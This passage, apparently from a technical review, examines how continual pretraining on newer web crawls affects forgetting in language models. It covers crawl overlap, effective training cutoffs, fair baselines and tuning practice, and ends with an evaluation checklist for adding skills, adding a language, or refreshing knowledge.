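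They also updated Llama-3.2-3B in three rounds of six months each. Its score on questions from before the cutoff went from 0.536 to 0.552, then 0.550, then 0.535. This suggests that three rounds do no lasting harm, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a hundred rounds.

### Better scores without new facts

The models may have improved on old questions without remembering more. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after their last training crawl, so the answers couldn't have been in the training text. Five of the six models still improved on these, and the average gain across all six was 0.028, almost exactly the same as on questions from before the cutoff. Öncel and colleagues interpret the improvement on the new questions as a gain in knowledge and reasoning suited to the period.

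The three-round experiment supports the same conclusion. After the first round, Llama-3.2-3B had been trained on no text from later than mid-2024, yet its score on questions from the first half of 2025 had risen from 0.507 to 0.566. The other two rounds raised it to 0.589, so most of the gain came before the training data could have included the news in question.

One possible explanation is that the models became better at answering this kind of question. On true-or-false questions from before the cutoff, Gemma's macro-F1 rose by 0.10 but its accuracy rose by only 0.04, which suggests it had stopped favouring one of the two answers. Its score on multiple-choice questions from the same period fell slightly. A general improvement in answering questions could hide a modest loss of old facts.

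### Answers gained and answers lost

Öncel and colleagues looked beneath the averages by checking each question before and after the update. An answer counts as gained if it went from wrong to right and as lost if it went from right to wrong. These are the shares of all true-or-false questions:

| Model | Before the cutoff: gained | Before the cutoff: lost | After the cutoff: gained | After the cutoff: lost |
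|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0% | 12.3% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3% | 10.4% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7% | 10.2% | 10.7% | 11.8% |

Every model, including those whose average rose, got some old questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. OLMo2-1B had correctly answered about 55% of the questions from before its cutoff, so losing 12.3% of all questions means it lost more than a fifth of its correct answers.

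Across 191 pairs of figures from different models, learning rates and datasets, losses rose with gains. The best-fitting line was

$$\text{lost} = 0.60 \times \text{gained} + 0.025.$$

On this line, a model that gains 20% of the answers loses 14.5%, for a net improvement of 5.5 points. A model that gains less than about 6% loses more than it gains. Gains were larger than losses in 82% of cases.

Öncel and colleagues suggest that facts share the same weights, so writing a new one disturbs old ones. Guessing could produce much the same pattern, because any further training may change a model's guess on a true-or-false question, in either direction. The right-hand side of the table supports this explanation. The models lost a larger share of their answers about events after the cutoff than about events before it, although they could only have guessed or inferred the answers about later events.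 Many of the losses on old questions are probably changed guesses too.

The counts also warrant some caution. For OLMo2-7B before the cutoff, they imply a gain of 16.7 percentage points, but the accuracy scores in the same paper rise by only about 7 points.

### How the learning rate was chosen

Öncel and colleagues tried between two and nine learning rates per model and reported the one that worked best. They describe no separate set of questions for choosing the learning rate, so the reported scores probably overstate the method's performance, since the best of several noisy results tends to be higher than a fresh test would give. The noise seems modest, though. When they retrained two of the models to check, scores changed by up to 0.015 on new questions and 0.003 on old ones.

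Other learning rates gave worse results. At 0.00001, Llama-3.2-1B's macro-F1 on old true-or-false questions fell from 0.60 to 0.47, though its accuracy fell by only 0.03. OLMo2-1B improved at 0.000001 but fell below its starting score at 0.000026. The latter rate is close to the 0.00003 that the paper recommends when the main aim is recalling facts, a figure that comes mainly from Gemma.

Choosing among learning rates can't explain all of the gains, however. The detailed results list only one rate for OLMo2-7B, the model that gained most. The researchers also updated three Qwen3 models without tuning the rate, reusing those from similar Llama models. All three improved, by an average of 0.039 on questions from after the cutoff and 0.016 on those from before it, though the researchers had to assume a cutoff because Qwen's developers don't publish one. The gain on old questions seems to remain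 when the learning rate isn't chosen for its results, but it may be nearer 0.01 or 0.02 than 0.03.

### How much of a later crawl is new

Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to overlap between crawls. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in their crawls were absent from earlier ones. FineWeb-Edu removes near-duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls, because removing them everywhere had lowered text quality. Training on a later crawl therefore replays some data from earlier ones, even when no replay is added.

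Common Crawl counts a page as a "revisit" if an earlier crawl captured the same URL, even if the page's content has changed since. When Common Crawl compares the exact content of its monthly crawls, the overlap is about as small as the estimate's 1% error. This comparison understates repetition because a single changed date makes two copies count as different.

Comparisons that count near-identical texts as repeats find more repetition. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) reports that about 20% of web texts from South Slavic countries reappeared in near-identical form after two years. Web addresses seem to last longer than the text on them. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) found in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* that about 27% of addresses on German university sites turn over each year, so roughly half would survive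 for two years.

Websites persist across crawls longer than individual pages do. *ClueWeb22* (2022) compared the crawls from July and August 2022 and found few URLs in common but a large overlap in domains. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, modelled the crawls from 2020 to 2025 as a permanent core of about 40% of domains, with the rest entering and leaving. Much of the replay in a new crawl probably consists of similar pages from the same sites and new pages that repeat old facts.

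The obvious experiment would be to train one copy of a model only on pages from new web addresses and another on pages from revisited ones, but Öncel and colleagues didn't run it. They argue that nobody can build a fully separate corpus because most developers keep their pretraining data private, but OLMo2's data is public.

The closest evidence comes from the longer study, where Li and colleagues also removed duplicates only within each crawl in their main runs. They then tried removing text that had already appeared in recent crawls, restarting the comparison every ten crawls. With half replay, backward regret on NumPy rose from 0.029 to 0.085, while on unchanged Wikipedia facts it fell slightly, from 0.017 to 0.014. Repeated pages evidently helped preserve knowledge of a rare subject, whereas common facts appeared in enough other places to be retained without them.

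### Why one study found forgetting and the other didn't

Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the crawls overlapped in both studies. They differ in several other ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Öncel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 110 billion tokens from one 2013 crawl | Released models trained on 2 to 15 trillion tokens |
| New text | 110 or 330 billion tokens, over 11 years | 6 or 40 billion tokens, over 16 months at most |
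| Main test | Loss on all the text of older crawls | Questions about old and new events |
| Point of comparison | A model retrained on every crawl | The same model before the update |
| Learning rate | Chosen on the first ten crawls | Best of those tried on the reported questions |

The longer study added up to three times as much text as the starting checkpoint was trained on, while the shorter one added at most 2%. The studies also use different baselines. A model could score higher on old questions than it did before the update and still have positive regret because it does worse than a model retrained on all the data.

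The two studies mostly agree where their measurements are most similar. Both found that average scores on standard tasks hardly changed. The longer study found little forgetting over its first ten crawls at a suitable learning rate, and only modest losses on lasting facts after all 114. But it found clear forgetting in the loss on whole pages after many updates, which the shorter study didn't measure.

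### What is left of the premise

Chen and colleagues' claim that changes in the pretraining text are what really cause forgetting is too broad for newer web crawls. A short update can leave average performance on older material unchanged or slightly better, even without deliberate replay. Over a decade of updates, forgetting does appear, but it is small compared with the effect of an abrupt switch. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, loss on English text rose by 1.39 after training on German without replay, while backward regret over the web-crawl updates averaged 0.082. The two figures come from different models and are calculated differently, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

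Whether a corpus shift causes forgetting depends on how different the new text is, how much of the old material it repeats, how long training lasts, and the learning rate. Öncel and colleagues go too far when they call catastrophic forgetting a property of streams that don't overlap. Li and colleagues trained on overlapping crawls, and their model still declined on NumPy for eight years.

The shorter study also comes close to comparing new text with new tasks, which Chen and colleagues did not do. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 74% of the true-or-false questions from before its cutoff, and 73% or 74% after training on newer crawls, depending on the learning rate. When it was fine-tuned on instructions instead, it answered 61% correctly. For OLMo2-7B, newer crawls raised the figure from 62% to 69%, while fine-tuning on instructions lowered it to 50%. Fine-tuning on instructions therefore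 hurt accuracy on these questions more than training on a year or more of new web text did. Part of that drop may come from a change in scoring, because the researchers scored the instruction-tuned models on the models' written answers.

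## How to choose tests, baselines and scores for each setting

People usually test for forgetting to decide how to update a model. A useful test closely copies the planned update and measures the losses that would matter afterwards. Three common updates are adding skills, adding a language and refreshing the model's knowledge, and each needs a different test design.

A hospital that wants one model to write discharge letters, then code diagnoses, then sort referrals is adding skills. It should train and test the exact checkpoint it will use on a sequence of tasks, with about the planned number of examples. If the order isn't settled, it should try several. If the finished system will have to infer which task it faces, the test should not identify the task. The test should also cover abilities that none of the tasks teach, since TRACE found large losses there. If instructions and examples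 would fit in a prompt, the hospital should include the frozen model, prompted with them, as a baseline. For an agent with a memory, it should also measure how much better the agent performs with its history than without it.

A developer adding German to an English model faces one abrupt corpus shift. They must choose how much German to use, how much English to replay and how high to set the learning rate, and testing on a stream of classification tasks can't guide those choices. The developer should measure loss and task scores in both languages, because replay in the German experiment protected average loss better than trivia accuracy. It also matters whether the learning rate had already fallen before the starting checkpoint, and whether the replayed English came from the original corpus or a substitute.

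To test a knowledge refresh, a developer should train on text in date order, at the planned interval, for enough rounds to show losses that build up slowly. The results are hard to interpret unless the developer knows how much of each new crawl repeats older ones. Counting repeated web addresses gives a very different answer from counting near-identical text, so the developer should say which count they report.

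### What each test can detect

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tasks in the stream | Loss of a skill the model was trained on | Damage to everything else |
| General tests outside the stream | Loss of abilities that no task retrains | Losses that cancel out in the average |
| Loss on old text | Small, widespread changes in prediction | Whether a user would notice them |
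| Dated questions, sorted by when their answers became known | New facts learned and old ones lost | The difference between knowledge and better guessing |
| Static benchmark | A broad collapse in ability | Most of the effect of a knowledge refresh |
| Fine-tuning, then testing | Whether the checkpoint is still a good starting point | Losses that the labelled examples repair |

Loss is more sensitive than accuracy. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that answer rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but accuracy stays the same because the right answer is still the most probable. Li and colleagues relied on loss for their dated tests because they struggled to find accuracy-based versions that gave a clear signal above the noise with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters.

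In the web datasets that Thomas and colleagues studied, documents became longer over the years and the tokenizer encoded them more efficiently. Both changes can affect the average loss per token, so tests on dated text should report regret instead of raw loss.

A static benchmark used to test a knowledge refresh can have outdated answers, as well as averages that hardly move. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used benchmarks of factual accuracy and found that a considerable share of their questions were outdated. A model that learns the current answer to such a question loses a mark, so a successful refresh can look like forgetting. The study covered few models and none of the largest, but whether an answer is outdated doesn't depend on the model being tested.

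### Fine-tuning before the test

In *Lifelong Pretraining*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) continued pretraining RoBERTa-base on research papers from four fields in turn: biomedicine, computer science, materials science and physics. After each field, they fine-tuned the checkpoint on labelled datasets from the fields covered so far and tested the fine-tuned models.

This suits a team that fine-tunes a model for every job, because it measures how good a starting point the checkpoint is. But the model can also relearn what it lost from the labelled examples. The table shows results for biomedicine, the first of the four fields, after pretraining on all of them. In ChemProt, the model classifies relations between chemicals and proteins, and in RCT, it classifies the role of each sentence in a medical abstract.

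| Pretraining | Log perplexity on biomedical text | ChemProt, fine-tuned | RCT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.993 | 82.0 | 78.1 |
| Four fields in sequence | 1.654 | 82.1 | 79.6 |
| Sequence with replay, 100,000 stored examples | 1.737 | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| Sequence with replay, 10 million stored examples | 1.438 | 82.9 | 80.0 |
| Joint training on all four | 1.289 | 82.9 | 80.7 |
| Biomedical papers only | 1.210 | 83.7 | 81.1 |

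The larger replay store lowered perplexity on biomedical text by 26% but barely changed the scores after fine-tuning, so looking only at those scores would hide the improvement.

Fine-tuning may have repaired the loss by teaching the model the missing material again, or the tasks may never have depended on that material. Varying the number of labelled examples can help distinguish these explanations, because fine-tuning should repair less of the loss with fewer examples. Jin and colleagues varied this number when they compared sequentially pretrained models with a model that was not updated, and the additional pretraining generally helped more when there were fewer examples. This suggests that a large labelled set can make up for some missing pretraining.

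Even after fine-tuning, though, the model trained on all four fields in sequence scored about 1.5 points lower on both datasets than the model trained only on biomedical papers.

Instruction tuning may hide differences in the same way. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) compares models that were pretrained on text ending at different dates and then fine-tuned on the same pre-1999 instructions. The model whose pretraining matched the test period still beat the average of the others, but by less than in an earlier study. The researchers suspect that the shared old instructions made the models more alike. A developer can guard against this by testing the base checkpoint as well as the finished chat model.

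### How much the date of the text matters

Two older studies seem to disagree about whether the date of the pretraining text still matters after fine-tuning.

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, worked with GPT-2 on eight tasks. They kept each test set fixed and changed the date of the training data, so a harder test couldn't explain a lower score. One task was to identify a US politician's party from a tweet. These are the scores on tweets from 2020:

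| Further pretraining | Labels from 2015 | Labels from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 78.0 |
| Tweets from 2015 | 47.5 | 76.9 |
| Tweets from 2020 | 50.8 | 78.3 |

New labels added about 30 points, while further pretraining on new tweets added at most 2.4. Luu and colleagues conclude that updating the language model is no substitute for up-to-date labels.

This task is an extreme case, however. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier trained on the 2015 data therefore learned outdated party proportions as well as outdated language. At the other extreme, models predicting Yelp ratings lost as little as one point over five years.

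By contrast, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that the pretraining date matters. They pretrained four models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned them on five of the same eight tasks. Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.41 points, and fine-tuning on labels from the same period as the test didn't remove the gap. Each year between the labels and the test lowered scores by 2.84 points. In a model with 20 million parameters, the pretraining date had almost no effect.

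The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions. In the table above, with labels from 2020, switching the pretraining tweets from 2015 to 2020 adds 1.4 points, or 0.28 per year. Longpre and colleagues also report 0.28 points per year for this task. The exact match is a coincidence, since the models and calculations differ, but both studies find a small effect that fine-tuning doesn't remove.

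The decision being made determines which result matters more. A team that maintains one classifier should spend on new labels. The supplier of a general model can't label data for every use, so pretraining on newer text may be the only update available. A small yearly loss in performance also adds up if the model is used for years.

Longpre and colleagues also found that models trained on text up to 2022 did worse than older models on tests from the Obama years. A model can therefore look weaker than it is when the test is older or newer than its training data. Evaluators can detect this bias by using tests from several periods.

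### Why a stated cutoff can mislead

Most researchers split dated questions into old and new at the model's stated training cutoff. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) show in *Dated Data* that this date can be years away from the period that best matches a model's knowledge.

They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia. For models trained on the Pile, this cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. The Pile's creators included this copy three times, which helped it outweigh older versions.

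The RedPajama models, by contrast, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from around mid-2019, even though their training data included a copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. New web crawls contain many old pages, and deduplication filters often miss copies that differ slightly. Even FalconRW, which excluded Wikipedia's own site, contained Wikipedia text from other sites.

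Using a model's stated cutoff to separate old questions from new ones can hide forgetting. Suppose a model has a stated cutoff of 2023, but its answers mostly reflect the 2019 versions of articles. A question about a change in 2021 counts as old, although the model may never have learned the answer well. If it learns that answer during the update, the average score on old questions rises, which can hide losses on earlier facts.

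Researchers can reduce the problem by estimating the effective cutoff themselves. The method requires access only to the model's probabilities, not its training data, and the estimates stayed consistent with as few as 100 articles. Researchers should estimate the cutoff separately for each important source, because on *New York Times* articles the effective cutoffs of the models tested did match the stated ones. They could also leave out questions from around the cutoff, since the estimate is a range of months rather than an exact date.

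### Choosing baselines

The simplest baseline is the original model with no update. It shows whether the update was worth doing, but not which part of the update helped. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to predict hashtags on tweets from 2020, it scored 56.4. Pretraining it on 2020 tweets before fine-tuning raised the score to 59.9, but using 2014 tweets instead raised it to 59.6, so nearly all of the gain came from pretraining on tweets rather than from using recent ones.

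Luu and colleagues' results on scientific papers follow the same pattern. With labels from before 2000, further pretraining on pre-2000 papers raised the score on 2010–2016 papers from 57.2 to 66.4. Further pretraining on 2010–2016 papers raised it only slightly more, to 66.8. A test of whether fresh data helps therefore needs a second control, a model given the same amount of extra training on old text of the same kind. This control also shows any harm from restarting the learning rate.

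Plain sequential training needs a learning rate tuned as carefully as that of any method compared with it. Otherwise, a new method could appear to prevent forgetting only because it uses a lower learning rate.

As on the long task stream, a good method can beat the joint-training baseline. In the four-field experiment, one method that kept the new model's predictions close to the old model's did better than joint training on all four datasets from the first two fields. Joint training may also be impossible, for instance if the developer no longer has the old data. In a stream of dated text, joint training uses pages that didn't exist when the earlier checkpoints were due.

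For many developers, retraining from scratch is the realistic alternative to updating a model. A fair comparison gives both methods the same amount of computation, which requires deciding what computation to count. On Li and colleagues' static benchmark, the model retrained in July 2024 beat every updated model with the same total of 220 billion tokens. But half of each updated model's tokens went into the original 2013 checkpoint, which a developer would already have. If only new computation counts, retraining should get 110 billion tokens, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

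A single retrained model also becomes outdated as new data appears, whereas Li and colleagues produced a new model for every crawl by updating an earlier one, using less than half the computation of retraining every two years. A study should therefore report the total computation, the computation used after the starting checkpoint, and how often users get a new model.

Comparisons between update methods should also give each method the same amount of computation. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, plain sequential training took two passes through the model per batch, one forward and one backward, while their best distillation methods took the equivalent of 3.3 to 5.5. When they cut the simpler distillation method to 2.4 passes, its RCT score fell from 81.2 to 79.8, the same as plain training with equal computation. Counting tokens alone would miss these differences. Li and colleagues, for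 example, don't adjust for the extra memory and running time that elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting require.

### Tuning without seeing the future

Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or the share of replayed data. Researchers often run the whole stream of tasks with many settings and report the best result. As van de Ven and Tolias point out, this uses data from all the tasks to choose the settings, although the model is supposed to be trained on each task once and in order. A developer updating a real model can't choose settings this way because next year's data isn't available yet.

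In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) propose tuning on one stream and testing on another that has the same number of tasks and classes but different data. For each method, they tried 30 random settings on the first stream, averaging over five task orders, and then applied the best setting unchanged to the second.

They ran more than 8,000 experiments in image classification. On the stream used for tuning, newer methods generally scored higher than older ones, as the original papers had reported. On a fresh stream of ImageNet photographs, two of the newest methods, FOSTER and MEMO, scored lower than several older ones, and another recent method, BEEF, sometimes failed to train. The experiments don't show how often this happens with language models, but the usual procedure has the same flaw there.

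Li and colleagues cite this work as their reason for tuning on only the first ten crawls, which is a different solution. Jin and colleagues had earlier taken a similar approach, choosing general settings on the first field and method-specific settings on the first two. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) also divides the stream, allowing repeated passes over one part for tuning and a single pass over the rest for the final run.

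Tuning on early stages matches what a developer could do in practice, but it can miss forgetting that appears late, as it did in the web-crawl study. Tuning on a separate but similar stream avoids this problem, if one exists. For example, a developer who plans to add German could tune on French. The web has only one history, though, so for a knowledge refresh the early stages may be the best data available. In that case, researchers should report scores for the tuning period and the later period separately.

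### When the ranking reverses

Here is an invented example of two update methods, each tested on a stream of eight tasks and on a stream of dated web text.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer on the task stream | −2 | −9 |
| Regret on old text | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Regret on new text | 0.10 | 0.01 |

X looks much better than Y on the task stream. On the web text, X retains old text slightly better but learns new text much less well. Its perplexity on new text is 10.5% above the reference model's, compared with 1% for Y.

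For a knowledge refresh, the evidence favours Y, because learning new text is the purpose of the update. How strongly it does so depends on how much the old text matters. If $w$ is the weight on old text and $1-w$ the weight on new text, X has the lower overall regret only when

$$0.02w + 0.10(1-w) < 0.03w + 0.01(1-w),$$

which means $w > 0.9$. A developer would have to care at least nine times as much about old text as about new text to prefer X, and such a developer might not need an update at all.

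For adding skills, the evidence points towards X, but the final average also depends on how well each method learned the tasks in the first place:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{i,i} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}.$$

With eight tasks, forgetting lowers X's final average by 1.75 points and Y's by 7.875. Y would still finish ahead if it scored, on average, over 6.125 points higher than X just after learning each task. This is plausible because a method that learns new text poorly may also learn new tasks poorly. The comparison also requires the same task boundaries for both methods, because moving the boundaries can change backward transfer.

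Neither result helps much with adding a language. Next year's English web pages are far more like the old corpus than German is, so a method that handles one shift well may fail at the other. The developer needs a separate test that includes the new language.

A developer who wants both fresh knowledge and new skills could refresh the model with Y and then fine-tune it with X. The task stream should start from Y's checkpoint, since the original checkpoint may forget a different amount.

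### A checklist

| | Adding skills | Adding a language | Refreshing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Exact release, including any earlier fine-tuning | Exact training step, and whether the learning rate had already fallen | Exact training step, with stated and effective cutoffs |
| Stream | Planned tasks, in several orders | Old and new corpora, with token counts | Dated text in order, at the planned interval |
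| Boundaries | Where they fall, and who receives the task's identity | Abrupt switch or gradual mixture | Length of each period, and any learning-rate restart |
| Overlap with earlier data | Benchmark datasets already in pretraining | Amount of the new language already in the old corpus | Repeated addresses and near-identical text, counted separately |
| Update budget | Examples, passes and learning rate | New and replayed tokens, and total computation | Tokens and computation per update, and number of updates |
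| Tests | Earlier tasks and general abilities, with and without examples in the prompt | Loss and task scores in both languages | Loss on old and new text, and dated questions with answers gained and lost |
| Baselines | Frozen model with prompts, sequential fine-tuning, joint training | No update, switch without replay, joint training | No update, extra training on old text, sequential training, retraining at equal computation |
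| Reference model for the main score | The same model just after it learned each task | The starting checkpoint for the old language, joint training for both | A model trained on all periods together |
| Tuning | A separate stream with the same structure | A different added language | The earliest periods only |
| Main scores | Final average, alongside backward transfer | Loss added in the old language, alongside loss in the new one | Regret on old, current and future text |
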